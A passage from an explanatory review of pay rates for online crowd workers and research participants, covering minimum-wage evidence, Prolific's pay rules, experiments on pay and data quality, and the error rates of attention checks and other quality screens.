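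Williamson called on journals to publish only studies that pay an ethical rate, and on universities and grantmakers to set standards too, so that pay would not be left to individual researchers. A third objection is that making such rates compulsory would leave workers with less work.

### Would a mandatory minimum leave workers with less work?

The most detailed evidence for this reply comes from Stanton and Thomas's *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?* (2025), a study of a large freelance marketplace where buyers post jobs, workers from around the world bid an hourly wage, and the buyer hires one of them or nobody. The data cover about 170,000 hourly jobs posted between January 2008 and June 2010.

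Stanton and Thomas estimated each side's *surplus*, the amount by which a deal beats the next best option. A worker who would have done a job for $7 an hour and gets $9 has a surplus of $2. To estimate the lowest wage workers would accept, they measured how strongly buyers reacted to higher bids, then assumed that workers bid as high as was worthwhile given those reactions. Hired workers gained about $1.97 an hour and buyers about $2.27, so workers got 46% of the total. In a 2023 survey of 113 workers on the platform, respondents also reported earning well above the lowest rate they would have accepted.

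Unpaid time spent applying for jobs offset much of this gain. Only 8% of applicants were ever hired. If each application took five minutes, as Stanton and Thomas assume, the time spent applying offset about $2.6 million of the $4.5 million that workers gained.

The researchers then simulated a 10% tax on buyers, similar to a payroll tax. Workers' bids, including the tax, rose by about 9%, so buyers paid nearly all of the tax. Buyers became about a quarter less likely to hire for a job they posted. Fewer of them gained hiring experience, and experienced buyers posted fewer jobs because they remembered the higher prices. Job posts by experienced buyers fell by 67%, and workers' long-run surplus fell by 59%. Returning all the tax revenue to workers reduced their loss to 37%.

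The effect on workers depends almost entirely on how many jobs buyers stop posting. With the number of posts held constant, the refunded tax made workers 16% better off. If buyers ignored past prices when deciding whether to post again, workers still gained about 12% in the long run. Stanton and Thomas also simulated a wage floor of $7 an hour, which is closer to what Williamson wants. It generally lowered the surplus of both workers and buyers, and produced small gains only when the simulation let buyers switch between workers and assumed that past prices did not affect how many jobs they posted.

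*Price floors and employer preferences* (Horton, 2025) supports part of this picture with an experiment in which an online labour market randomly assigned minimum hourly wages to firms posting jobs. Wages rose substantially for the workers hired. Hiring fell somewhat and hours worked fell a lot, partly because firms chose more productive workers who finished sooner. When the platform later applied a minimum to everyone, Horton found a large drop in the number of jobs it affected. The minimum was only $3 an hour, according to Stanton and Thomas, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a $15 rate.

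These findings are a serious warning about rules for freelance marketplaces, but there is reason to doubt that they apply to research tasks. The typical worker hired in Stanton and Thomas's study billed about 71 hours for a job, after the buyer had chosen among rival bids. A research task takes minutes, hundreds of people do it, and the requester sets the price. Stanton and Thomas also note that small tasks on sites like Mechanical Turk differ from the jobs they studied.

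When workers cannot easily leave over low pay, an employer can hold wages below what the work is worth, and a moderate minimum wage can raise pay without reducing the amount of work. Dube and colleagues found this kind of employer power on Mechanical Turk. Their estimate suggests that many requesters could have paid more and still benefited from the work, though it does not show how requesters would have reacted to a minimum.

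Researchers may also react to higher pay differently from businesses, depending on whether their budget or their sample size is fixed. Suppose a laboratory has $2,500 to spend on ten-minute tasks. At $7.25 an hour it buys about 2,070 responses, or 345 hours of work. At $15 it buys 1,000 responses, or 167 hours. Workers receive $2,500 either way, and at the higher rate they work about half as long for it, but fewer people get a share and the sample is smaller. If the laboratory instead needs exactly 1,000 responses, its spending rises from about $1,208 to $2,500 and workers as a group earn more. Workers lose income only if researchers cancel studies, or replace people with software or lower-paid workers abroad.

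AI companies probably have even less reason to cut back. Ganguli and colleagues estimated that their crowd workers cost at least $60,000 and that engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. Paying the workers a third more would have added about $20,000, or roughly 3%, to a project that cost at least $600,000.

Stanton and Thomas's simulation and Horton's experiment both concern rules that cover many buyers at once, so neither is a reason for an individual researcher to pay less. A single requester who raises pay from $8 to $15 and keeps the same sample size leaves the rest of the market almost unchanged.

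### Can pay be too high?

Research ethicists have also long worried about paying too much. An *undue inducement* is an offer so attractive that it leads people to accept risks they would otherwise refuse, or to hide facts that would disqualify them. In AI safety work, the risk is mostly psychological. A generous rate for red teaming could attract people who would be better off avoiding graphic or hateful material, and those who most need the money would find it hardest to refuse.

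The concern is reasonable, but lowering the pay is a poor way to address it. Someone desperate for money may well take the task at $8 an hour too, and would then have to spend two and a half times as long with the same material to earn as much as at $20. If the work is too harmful for a person at $20 an hour, it is too harmful at $8. An ethics board can therefore ask whether it would approve the task at a token payment. If so, the risks are acceptable and better pay does not add to them; if not, the task itself needs to change. This test does not settle every case, because a very large sum could still stop people from thinking carefully about a risk they might reasonably have declined, but such sums are rare in crowd work.

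The conditions attached to a payment can put more pressure on workers than its size does. In the Outlier project that paid nothing for failed attacks, workers who had spent 90 minutes on an attack had a strong reason to try something more extreme. Ganguli and colleagues interviewed online safety professionals, who warned about this sort of pressure and recommended paying for time, without quotas. The team followed this advice for its Upwork reviewers, paying them at least $20 an hour, but paid its Mechanical Turk workers per set.

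The team also reduced the risk directly by warning workers about the content, letting them choose topics within their own tolerance, and encouraging them to take breaks and alternate with less harmful tasks. In 49 survey responses, 15 reviewers gave average ratings of 0.31 for feeling upset and 1.73 for feeling attentive, on a scale from 0 to 4. The respondents were a small group who were still doing the work and chose to answer, so the results cannot rule out harm to people who had left.

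### From the price of a task to an hourly wage

Any of these standards requires a way to convert between task prices and hourly pay:

hourly wage = 60 × price ÷ (minutes on the task + unpaid minutes)

Ganguli and colleagues found that workers could complete at least two sets an hour, so pay of $7.50 to $9.50 per set came to at least $15 to $19 an hour, which met or exceeded California's minimum wage. But a worker who needed 40 minutes for a $7.50 set would have earned only $11.25 an hour. To earn at least $15 an hour, a worker had to finish a $7.50 set within 30 minutes or a $9.50 set within 38.

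Thirty minutes is a short time for a set of five conversations, since it leaves six minutes for each. If a conversation had the suggested four turns, the worker had 90 seconds per turn and no time left to plan the attack or rate its success. Many conversations were shorter, so the pace was easier to keep. But because the pay per set was fixed, the workers who took the most care earned the least per hour.

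Unpaid time lowers the hourly wage further. A $2.50 task that takes ten minutes pays $15 an hour. If the worker also spends four minutes per task searching, reading instructions or dealing with a broken page, the wage falls to $10.71 an hour (60 × 2.50 ÷ 14). To pay $15 an hour for all 14 minutes, the requester would have to offer $3.50.

The plugin study by Toxtli and colleagues recorded 33 unpaid minutes for every 67 paid ones. At that ratio, a task advertised at $15 an hour pays about $10 per hour worked, and the advertised rate would have to be about $22.40 for the worker to earn $15.

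Whether a requester owes workers that full adjustment is debatable. A shop pays its staff while they wait for customers, but crowd workers may be searching through hundreds of requesters' tasks, and no single requester controls how long that takes. The case is stronger for making requesters pay for the unpaid time they cause, such as time spent on a screening questionnaire, long instructions or a page that fails to load. Researchers can measure this time and include it in the pay.

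### Setting and checking a rate

Requesters often misjudge how long a task will take, as Kummerfeld did with two language tasks meant to pay $12 an hour. Requesters can get a better estimate from a small pilot with real workers, since colleagues who already know the task will finish too quickly.

Suppose nine people in a pilot take 8, 9, 9, 10, 12, 13, 15, 18 and 30 minutes. The median is 12, so a target of $15 an hour gives a price of $3.00. Researchers favour the median because one person who took a break can't distort it, whereas the mean of these times is almost 14 minutes. But at $3.00, four of the nine would earn less than $15 an hour, and the person who took 18 minutes would earn $10. Pricing the task for 18 minutes, at $4.50, would bring everyone except the slowest worker up to $15. For a standard meant to protect people, pricing for a slower worker is often better than using the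 median.

Once the full study is running, the researcher can compare the estimated completion time with the actual median and pay the difference. If the median turns out to be 16 minutes, the $3.00 task should have paid $4.00, and the researcher owes every worker another $1.00. Giving the bonus only to slow workers would pay them more for the same task because they took longer, and would encourage others to slow down.

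*Fair Work* (Whiting, Hugh and Bernstein, 2019) automated this process for Mechanical Turk. Once a requester added one line of code to a task, the system asked workers how long the task had taken, combined their answers, and automatically paid bonuses if the pay fell below the minimum wage. Workers' reported times were close to the times the researchers observed from their behaviour, even though the bonuses gave them a reason to exaggerate. The system also estimated pay more accurately than requesters did. Researchers on any platform can do something similar by asking workers at the end of a task how many minutes it took.

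Prolific builds a similar check into its platform. Researchers must pay at least $8 (£6) an hour, and Prolific recommends at least $12 (£9), with more for demanding tasks or hard-to-reach participants. The base payment must meet the minimum without counting bonuses or prize draws, and in a study with several rounds, each round must meet it separately.

When a researcher publishes a study on Prolific, its hourly rate is based on the researcher's estimate of how long it will take. As submissions arrive, Prolific recalculates the rate from the median time participants actually took. In its example, a researcher offers £2 for a study expected to take 20 minutes, or £6 an hour. If the median participant takes 40 minutes, the rate drops to £3 an hour and Prolific marks the study as underpaying. It notifies the researcher and shows participants the actual rate beside the intended one. Researchers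 have 22 days to make up the difference, and Prolific suspends the accounts of those who don't until they have corrected every underpaying study.

This is far more than Mechanical Turk did, but the check has gaps. It compares the median with the minimum, so up to half the participants in a study that passes can earn less than $8 an hour. A study advertised at $12 an hour can end up paying $9 without failing the check, although researchers who have to correct an underpaying study can choose to restore the original rate. People who run out of time or return a study unfinished normally get nothing. People excluded by a screening question must receive at least $0.14, which is about 63 seconds' pay at $8 an hour.

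## Does better pay produce better data, and whom does it attract?

Researchers often defend higher pay on the practical grounds that workers who earn more take more care. A higher rate can also change a dataset because fewer people quit halfway or because different people accept the task. If researchers advertise two rates and compare the answers, they can't tell whether the better-paid group tried harder or was already better at the task. To isolate effort, they have to change the pay after workers have accepted, or assign workers to pay levels at random once they have joined.

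### Do the same people try harder?

Two field experiments raised pay after workers had accepted a job, with different results. Gilchrist, Luca and Malhotra (2013), in *When 3+1 > 4*, hired 266 people and found that paying above the market wage from the start did not increase effort. A surprise raise after workers had accepted, with no prospect of more work, increased effort for the whole job. The economist Daniel Herbst raised the wages of a random group who had already accepted an hourly offer, and their effort did not change. Gilchrist and colleagues presented their raise as a gift, which may explain part of the difference.

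Image labelling is closer to safety work. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, randomly assigned 307 people to different instructions and pay. Some received precise rules for labelling the images, some received incomplete rules, and some received only a vague standard, like a law that bans "excessive speed" without setting a limit. Everyone earned £4.50, and half could also earn a £3 bonus for accuracy. Clear rules improved accuracy by 14% compared with the vague standard, while the bonus improved it by about 3%. Workers with both clear rules and the bonus were the most accurate, at about 87%, but they took 32% longer per image than the fastest group.

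The pay experiment with the largest differences in quality comes from legal research. Robertson and Yoon (2019), in *You Get What You Pay For*, gave the same ten questions to four groups of 250 US workers on Mechanical Turk. Four questions required calculation and six were logic puzzles that mostly required careful reading. Two groups received flat payments of $0.50 and $1.50, or $3 and $9 an hour at the advertised time of ten minutes. The other two received slightly smaller base payments, plus 10 cents for each correct answer.

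| Payment | Score out of 10 | Gain on 4 maths questions | Gain on 6 logic questions | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 5.2 | – | – | $0.13 |
| $0.25 + $0.10 per correct answer | 5.8 | 0.39 | 0.18 | $0.18 |
| $1.50 | 5.9 | 0.17 | 0.59 | $0.35 |
| $1.25 + $0.10 per correct answer | 6.2 | 0.42 | 0.63 | $0.40 |

The gains are relative to the lowest-paid group, and the costs include Amazon's fees. Bonuses improved the maths scores and higher base pay improved the logic scores. The two smallest gains, 0.17 and 0.18, could easily be due to chance. Robertson and Yoon suggest that a high base rate made workers think the requester had high standards and might reject poor work, or might offer more work later. They call the idea about future work somewhat speculative.

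The experiment can't show that these gains came from effort. Robertson and Yoon recruited the groups one after another in December 2018 and barred earlier participants from later rounds. They deliberately let workers see the pay before accepting, because they wanted to know how pay affects people's willingness to take a task as well as how well they do it. The first and lowest-paid group contained more people with postgraduate education, perhaps because keen survey-takers signed up first. Robertson and Yoon argue that this would have narrowed the gap between the groups, and adjusting for age, gender, education and income made little difference. Even so, people who ignore a $3-an-hour task and accept a $9 one may differ in ways that a demographic form doesn't record.

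Working time was also a poor guide to quality. The first three groups each averaged about six and a half minutes despite their different scores, while the best-paid group averaged about nine.

Accuracy bonuses also require a correct answer to check against, which preference comparisons usually lack. A requester could instead reward workers for agreeing with the majority, but that would pay them to guess what others think and discourage the minority views that a safety team may need to hear.

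### More work rather than better work

Several older studies found that higher pay brought in data faster without improving it. *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research* (Auer, Behrend and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2011 study by Buhrmester and colleagues that offered some Mechanical Turk workers 5 cents and others 50 cents. The better-paid task filled up sooner, but answers to personality questionnaires were about as consistent at either rate. Two later studies found that raising pay to $10 an hour improved data from workers in India but not in the United States, according to *Effects of pay rate and instructions on attrition in crowdsourcing research* (Ritchey, Jimenez-Gomez and Podlesnik, 2023).

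The best recent evidence on how pay affects the amount of work people do comes from *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't* (Adamo and Cantarella, 2026), a study of 1,632 people in Britain who work on Prolific. Participants reported what they had expected to earn in a recent week and how many hours they had worked, and the researchers checked reported earnings against Prolific's records. Participants also played a game in which they found and clicked on particular emojis in a grid. The grid kept growing while the pay per grid stayed the same, so each player had to decide when to stop. The researchers set the pay according to each person's own expectations, then randomly raised or lowered it by 5 to 20% in some rounds.

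In the ordinary working week, people who expected 10% more pay worked roughly 8 to 10% longer. When pay differed from what they expected by 10%, they changed their hours by only 3 to 4%. In the game, which displayed the rate on the screen, a 10% change in pay changed working time by about 11%. The gap nearly disappeared among people who could accurately recall their earnings, which suggests that the others had not noticed the difference. Pay cuts in the game had about twice the effect of raises.

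Dube and colleagues estimated a much smaller elasticity of 0.1 on Mechanical Turk, but they estimated how many workers a single requester would lose by paying less, whereas Adamo and Cantarella measured how long each person worked. The weekly estimates also rely partly on self-reported hours, and those wages were not randomly assigned. The study covers working time, not the quality of the answers. It suggests that requesters will attract more work with a clearly advertised rate than with occasional unexpected bonuses.

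### Fewer people drop out

The evidence on drop-out is more consistent. Ritchey and colleagues recruited 225 people on Prolific for about 20 minutes of repetitive learning games followed by a 66-question survey. They advertised either $7.25 or $14.50 an hour and told everyone they would be paid only after finishing both parts. Half the groups also received extra instructions, which described the task, warned that drop-outs would damage the research, and made participants type "I will complete the entire task".

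| Advertised pay | Standard instructions | Extra instructions |
|---|---|---|
| $7.25 an hour | 44% dropped out | 36% dropped out |
| $14.50 an hour | 24% dropped out | 23% dropped out |

Among people who received the standard instructions, doubling the pay multiplied the odds of finishing by about 2.5. The plausible range is wide (1.1 to 5.8) because the groups were small. The extra instructions had no statistically significant effect, though the drop from 44% to 36% in the low-paid groups is consistent with a modest one. An earlier study found that similar instructions more than halved drop-out in a five-minute survey.

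Prolific's guidance to researchers cites this trial as evidence that higher pay improves data quality, which overstates the result. Ritchey and colleagues found a weak correlation of 0.16 between participants' actual hourly pay and their game scores, and no correlation within any of the four groups. Hourly pay also depended on how quickly people finished, because the payment was fixed within each group. Drop-out could have affected the scores too, because more of the low-paid participants left before the end.

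Auer and colleagues tested pay on a larger scale on Mechanical Turk. They invited 359 US workers to complete a half-hour set of personality, reasoning and decision-making tests, then to repeat it several weeks later. The first round paid $0.50, $1 or $2, and the second paid the same, double or four times as much. At the start, 96% said they intended to come back, but only 18% of the lowest-paid group did, compared with 70% of the highest-paid group.

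The quality of their answers barely changed. Workers passed about 4.5 out of 5 attention checks on average, which are questions with an obvious or instructed answer, and pay made no significant difference. Better-paid participants answered the personality test more consistently across the two rounds, but the other measures showed no clear pattern. Auer and colleagues suggest that workers were careful even at very low pay because a rejection would have harmed their records. If so, part of the apparent quality of cheap data on Mechanical Turk came from the threat of not being paid. As in the legal research experiment, workers saw the pay before accepting, and the groups ran one after another.

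Low pay could still be the cheaper choice for a researcher who cares only about the budget. Before fees, Auer and colleagues' lowest-paid group cost $3.36 for each person who completed both rounds, while the highest-paid group cost $10.86. The two cheapest designs, which paid $0.50 and then either $1 or $2, each cost $3.00 per person. A study that loses four-fifths of its participants risks ending up with an unrepresentative group, but in this case the people who returned had much the same gender, race and employment status as the original sample.

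### Who accepts the task

A worker's *reservation wage* is the lowest rate at which they will accept a task. Reservation wages differ, so pay affects who takes part in a study as well as whether it fills up. A study that offers $8 an hour reaches only people willing to work for $8 or less. If those people would answer differently from the rest, the low rate distorts the results even when everyone responds carefully.

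In an experiment on Prolific, Aksoy and Nevo (2025, *Unlocking Insights into Prolific*) found that participants' hourly reservation wages, the lowest pay they would accept, correlated strongly with their economic and social characteristics. They concluded that low pay could bias a sample. Prolific's summary of the research also links reservation wages to attention span and economic preferences. Most participants wanted a higher hourly rate for longer studies.

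Aksoy and Nevo's results point to minimum rates of about $12.50 an hour for studies of up to 15 minutes and about $16 for studies of 30 minutes. At those rates, a 15-minute study should pay about $3.13 and a 30-minute study $8.00, more than twice as much. Prolific's recommended rate of $12 an hour is nearly enough for the shorter study but pays $2 too little for the longer one. Its compulsory minimum of $8 an hour is 36% below even the $12.50 rate, although Prolific cites this research to explain its pay rules. These rates are guides for reducing bias in one platform's pool, but they don't make that pool representative of the public, because even a generous rate reaches only people who have signed up.

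In a 2009 study by Harrison and colleagues, reported in Krawczyk's *What brings your subjects to the lab*, telling people different things about the fee for attending an experiment drew participants with different attitudes to risk. This kind of selection could bias a study of how people judge AI risks if its pay attracted unusually cautious or bold participants.

Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (natural language processing), surveyed Mechanical Turk workers about pay. Workers needed at least 100 completed tasks and a 97% approval rate, and the researchers listed no restriction by country. The survey paid $2.50, based on a target of $15 an hour. The researchers dropped 59 of the 207 responses (29%) as spam or incomplete. Decent pay and a high approval requirement therefore did not prevent unusable responses, but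 without a lower-paid version of the survey for comparison, we can't tell whether the pay made the problem better or worse.

The average respondent would not work for less than $13.72 an hour, and the median was $12. About 65% said they set their limit to match what they could earn elsewhere. These figures are close to Aksoy and Nevo's minimum for short studies, but workers can accept less than they say they would. The median task completed in Hara and colleagues' logs from 2014 to 2017 paid $2.54 an hour. Respondents also had some incentive to name a high figure to researchers asking about fair pay, and workers who wouldn't accept $15 an hour had no reason to answer. In addition, 70% said they earned more on Mechanical Turk than they could elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with the measured wages.

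Respondents were more positive about bonuses than the experiments would suggest. About 73% said bonuses would make them try harder, compared with 49% for higher pay. But some trusted bonuses only from requesters with a good reputation, since a requester could delay a bonus or never pay it.

Workers also warned against extremely high pay. One said it led people to rush to complete as many tasks as possible before others took them all. Huang and colleagues concluded that very high rates attract spammers and force attentive workers to speed up, which probably lowers the quality of everyone's work. This is plausible for a large batch of short tasks open to anyone, first come, first served. But the evidence is workers' opinions, not a comparison of pay rates, and Robertson and Yoon's best-paid group took the longest and scored the highest. Requesters can also remove the reason to rush without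 cutting pay, by limiting how many tasks each person can do or reserving places for invited workers.

Higher pay can also attract more productive workers. In Herbst's experiment, workers chose between an hourly wage and a standard payment per piece. A 10% higher hourly offer attracted additional workers who were about 1.4% more productive. Productive people had more to lose by giving up payment per piece, so the result may not apply to a survey that offers everyone the same fixed payment.

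### If better pay did not improve the data

In experiments, higher pay reduces drop-out and probably affects who takes part, but the evidence that it makes the same person more careful is mixed. *Are We The Baddies* (2025), a paper on the ethics of online research, argues that researchers who complain about careless participants may be getting "the data we deserve", and that adequate pay shows participants their answers matter. This argument is appealing because it gives researchers a self-interested reason to pay fairly.

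Basing the case for fair pay on data quality is also risky for workers, because it can give a researcher who cares only about accuracy a reason to underpay. In Robertson and Yoon's study, a requester could buy three answers at $0.50 for the price of one at $1.50. Suppose each $0.50 answer to a yes-or-no question is right 70% of the time and workers make their mistakes independently. The majority of three is then right about 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so three badly paid labels could be more accurate than one well-paid label. This calculation doesn't hold when workers share the same mistake, as Bai and colleagues' workers did when they favoured answers with broken web links.

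The moral arguments for fair pay concern what researchers owe workers, so they don't depend on whether better pay makes the data more accurate. Before paying its cleaners the minimum wage, a university does not check whether it makes them more thorough. Auer and colleagues found that paying badly might not reduce data quality, but argued that researchers still had an ethical obligation to treat workers fairly.

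Fair pay reduces precision when the budget is fixed. The laboratory with $2,500 to spend on ten-minute tasks got about half as many responses at $15 an hour as at $7.25. For a simple yes-or-no question, that widens the margin of error from about 2.2 percentage points to 3.1. The difference matters in a study looking for a small effect, and a study too small to answer its question wastes its participants' time. A researcher can shorten the survey, ask fewer questions or look for more money. If none of these works, the researcher cannot afford the study, and paying participants less would only make them cover the shortfall.

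## How well do quality checks separate careless or automated work from honest work?

Researchers pay as much for careless answers as for honest ones, so they add checks meant to find the careless ones. Every check passes some careless workers (*misses*) and fails some honest ones (*false alarms*). The number of people who failed a check doesn't show how many of them were honest.

### Instructions, nonsense and comprehension

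An instructed-answer item tells people which answer to choose, such as "strongly disagree". Prolific accepts these items only if the instruction is explicit and easy to read and does not depend on memory. It allows an instruction to select "green", for example, but considers "the second last option" needlessly confusing.

Failure rates depend heavily on the check. In *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, a 2019 study of Mechanical Turk workers, about a fifth of participants missed at least one of four checks, but 96 to 99% passed the plainest one, which asked them to select "Satisfied". The polling firm Morning Consult found failure rates from under 1% to well over 50% for checks within one survey. YouGov, another pollster, found that more people passed a check when it came late in the survey and contained no line break, though a line break should not affect a pure measure of carelessness.

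Some people who fail attention checks have read the instruction and chosen not to follow it. In *The Issue of Noncompliance in Attention Check Questions*, Silber and colleagues (2022) concluded that 61% of the people who failed an instructed item seemed to have done so deliberately. Some respondents found the checks controlling or annoying, and more people passed when the survey gave an understandable reason for the check.

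A nonsense item is a statement that any attentive person should agree with, or one that any attentive person should reject. Prolific's example of a good item is a claim to swim across the Atlantic to get to work every day. Its example of a bad one is a claim that the 1980 Olympics were in Berlin, which tests general knowledge because the Games were in Moscow. Prolific also forbids a neutral middle option and counts any degree of disagreement as a pass.

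Even checks that use absurd statements sometimes flag honest answers. Curran and Hauser (2019), in *I'm paid biweekly, just not by leprechauns*, had two groups of people think aloud while they responded to these statements. Participants occasionally gave valid reasons for answers that a researcher would have marked as wrong. According to CloudResearch, some agreed that they were "paid biweekly by leprechauns" because they were paid every two weeks. Others would not rule out an interest in "parabanjology", a made-up word, because it sounded interesting. How often this happened varied a lot between items, and items written specifically as checks worked better than borrowed or improvised ones.

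Researchers can also misjudge what a careful person would do. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, included the gibberish statements "I am ffhjhl" and "I am sqnmmp" and expected careful people's answers to them to be unrelated. On CloudResearch's Connect, the answers correlated at 0.99 because people treated the two meaningless statements alike. Kay dropped the pair.

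Comprehension questions test whether people have understood the instructions, so a failure may be the fault of whoever wrote the instructions. Prolific requires researchers to ask these questions at the start, keep the instructions visible and allow at least two attempts. It does not let researchers reject anyone for failing the questions.

Online failure rates mean little without a comparison group. In a 2022 study, Webb and Tangney judged only 2.6% of their 529 Mechanical Turk respondents valid, and many readers judged the whole platform by this result. Cuskley and Sulik (2024) showed that 329 of the 529 never took the survey, because they were ineligible or failed a quiz about the consent form. The quiz had a 40% failure rate, within the 25 to 45% range for similar questions in laboratory studies. About 10% of the remaining respondents failed the attention checks, compared with 14 to 18%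 of motivated or monitored participants in person and up to 28% of unmotivated ones.

### How many of the people who fail are honest?

Suppose 1,000 people take a survey and 100 of them are careless. An attention check is failed by 70% of the careless people and 4% of the 900 attentive ones. These rates are invented, though about 4% of inexperienced workers failed the plainest item in *Tapped out or barely tapped?* The check flags 70 careless people and 36 attentive ones, so about a third of the 106 people who fail were paying attention.

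If failures are independent, requiring two of them flags far fewer attentive people. Of the 900 attentive people, one or two fail both checks (0.04 × 0.04 × 900 = 1.4). Of the 100 careless people, 49 fail both (0.7 × 0.7 × 100), so 51 get through, compared with 30 before. With more checks, the researcher can catch most careless people and still require two failures.

| Rule | Careless people flagged (of 100) | Honest people flagged (of 900) | Honest share of those flagged |
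|---|---|---|---|
| Fail a single check | 70 | 36 | 34% |
| Fail both of two checks | 49 | 1 or 2 | 3% |
| Fail at least one of six checks | 100 | 195 | 66% |
| Fail at least two of six checks | 99 | 19 | 16% |

The worst rule in the table is to add more checks and flag anyone who misses one. In *The effectiveness of warning statements in reducing careless responding*, a 2024 study with six checks, 37 to 48% of each group missed at least one, and 20 to 27% missed two or more. Excluding people for a single failure would have removed up to twice as many participants as excluding them for two. Cuskley and Sulik discount a participant only after more than one failure, and Prolific sets the same threshold for studies of five minutes or longer.

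The share of honest people among those who fail also depends on how many people are careless. Justin Sulik, who co-wrote that paper, estimates that 5 to 10% of online data is junk, depending on the platform, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. If only 50 of the 1,000 people are careless, the single check flags 35 of them and 38 honest people, so most failures are false alarms. If 400 are careless, roughly what one assessment found on unfiltered Mechanical Turk, it flags 280 careless people and 24 honest ones. A failed check is therefore stronger evidence of carelessness on platforms where more people are careless.

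Real checks are not independent, because whatever made a person fail the first often makes them fail the next. Someone who resents being tested may refuse every instructed item, and someone reading in a second language may misunderstand each one. Suppose 61% of the 36 honest people who failed did so deliberately, the share Silber and colleagues found among everyone who failed. If those 22 people refuse both checks, the two-failure rule flags them along with the 49 careless people. The honest share of those flagged is then 31%, almost as high as with a single check. Careless people's failures are also correlated, which helps the researcher. If 70 of them read nothing, all 70 fail both checks and the honest share falls to 24%.

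Mixing different kinds of check reduces the overlap between honest and careless work. A person who refuses an order to click "green" may still give a normal answer to a question about swimming the Atlantic, and Prolific lets researchers use one of each to reach the required two. Mixing checks does little for people who struggle with the language.

### Careless people who pass

Kay also tested how much bad data gets past the usual checks. US participants on three platforms answered 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". Attentive people who agree with one should disagree with the other, so the answers should be negatively correlated. Most pairs were negatively correlated on Connect and Prolific. On Mechanical Turk, over 96% of the pairs were positively correlated, probably because many people gave the same or nearly the same answer to item after item.

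Kay then removed people who had averaged under two seconds per item, given the same answer to more than half the items in a row, or failed at least two of four items that told them which answer to choose, but the problem remained. Restricting recruitment to workers with more than 500 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95% did not solve it either. Checking whether each person contradicted themselves distinguished the platforms much better. Nearly half the Mechanical Turk participants answered the contradictory pairs in the same direction overall, compared with 1% on Connect and nobody on Prolific.

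Vetting participants before a survey may improve data quality more than checking their answers afterwards. *Assessing the Efficacy of a Participant-Vetting Procedure to Improve Data-Quality* (Rivera, Wilkowski and colleagues, 2022) compared three Mechanical Turk samples that answered the same political questionnaires. In the unvetted sample, answers to statements with opposite meanings correlated positively, when they should have correlated negatively. In a sample vetted by CloudResearch, the average correlation was −0.43. Removing people who failed checks within the survey, including 29 of 306 who missed two or more of four attention checks, strengthened it only to −0.52. CloudResearch's co-founder co-wrote the paper, and the samples were collected in different months, but the results fit Kay's.

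Any single check also becomes less effective as workers learn to recognise it. Prolific warns researchers that attention checks can change how participants behave in the rest of a study, and can amplify or undo an experiment's effect.

### Completion time

Researchers often treat very fast submissions as careless. One rule of thumb calls a submission exceptionally fast if its time is more than three standard deviations below the mean, where the standard deviation measures how widely the times are spread. If a survey takes 12 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, the limit is 12 − 15 = −3 minutes, so even someone who clicked through in ten seconds would pass.

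The rule fails because completion times can't fall below zero but can run to hours if someone leaves the page open. Slow times increase the standard deviation, which lowers the limit for fast ones. The nine pilot times used earlier to set a price were 8, 9, 9, 10, 12, 13, 15, 18 and 30 minutes, which give a limit of about −6.9 minutes. Without the 30-minute time, the limit would be +1.4 minutes.

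A better method is to take the logarithm of each time, calculate the limit from the logarithms, and convert it back to minutes. In the first example, if the logarithms follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is √ln(1 + (5/12)²), or about 0.40, and their mean is ln 12 − 0.08, or about 2.40. The limit is e^(2.40 − 3 × 0.40), or about 3.3 minutes, and a person could finish faster than that. For the nine pilot times the limit is 3.6 minutes, and dropping the slowest person raises it only to 4.9.

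Another option is a minimum completion time based on the survey's length. At Kay's two seconds per item, the minimum for a 60-item survey would be two minutes. Rettig and Blom (2024) note that very fast answers are a good sign of inattention, but that researchers have struggled to find a cut-off that works in practice.

Long completion times are even harder to interpret. A two-hour submission may come from someone watching television, but Cuskley and Sulik more often see people who open a survey, leave it for a while, and then answer attentively. They recommend recording the time for each response instead of the total. Setting a minimum time for a task doesn't help much. Mechanical Turk workers told Huang and colleagues that they often waited or did something else until the minimum had passed.

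### Known answers and majority answers

Requesters often mix *gold-standard items*, tasks whose answers they already know, into labelling work. This check works well when the answer is a fact, such as whether a photograph contains a bicycle. But workers may learn to spot these items, and the requester's own answer may be wrong.

Gold-standard items are much less reliable for judgements of harm or quality. Bai and colleagues' workers, whose data trained Anthropic's assistant, agreed with the company's researchers only about 63% of the time. If a requester used ten such comparisons as a gold-standard test and required seven matches, a worker with a 63% chance of agreeing on each would fail 54% of the time, and a person choosing at random would fail 83% of the time. Such a test would be of little use for judging an individual worker.

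Comparing workers with other raters avoids the need for a known answer, but it treats the majority's answer as correct. Suppose 30% of honest people would find a certain kind of message harmful, perhaps because it mocks a group they belong to, and 70% would not. If a requester checks each worker's answer against the majority of five others, that majority will call such a message harmless about 84% of the time. An honest worker who finds these messages harmful will therefore agree with the majority only about 16% of the time, while a careless worker who marks everything harmless will agree about 84% of the time.

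Reviewers of Anthropic's red-teaming transcripts often disagreed in this way. The majority can also be wrong. Huang and colleagues cite research in which some raters misread African American English as offensive, and a pool made up mostly of such raters would penalise the people who read it correctly.

Requesters can more safely judge workers by their agreement with others if they do so only in clear-cut cases, such as when an answer is plainly off the subject. They can also show a worker the same comparison twice, some time apart, and check whether the worker makes the same choice. Honest people sometimes change their minds, but this test doesn't require them to share anyone else's opinion.

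### Open text and AI-written answers

Many researchers check open-ended answers for signs of carelessness, such as nonsense, copied phrases and one-word replies, but the cause of such answers is often unclear. Webb and Tangney removed people whose self-descriptions seemed unusual or repetitive. Cuskley and Sulik object that several people in their early twenties might well write that they will get married or buy a car, and that bored participants sometimes give strange answers to questions that seem pointless.

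Answers that look machine-made may also come from people with limited English. Leib Litman, CloudResearch's co-founder, and his colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers with a history of poor data to name pictured objects that have different names in American and Indian English. According to the Association for Psychological Science, 96% gave the Indian names, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. The team also interviewed problem respondents on video and found real people, some of them part of an international trade in surveys and worker accounts. They were misrepresenting where they lived, but bot-detection software would not have found them.

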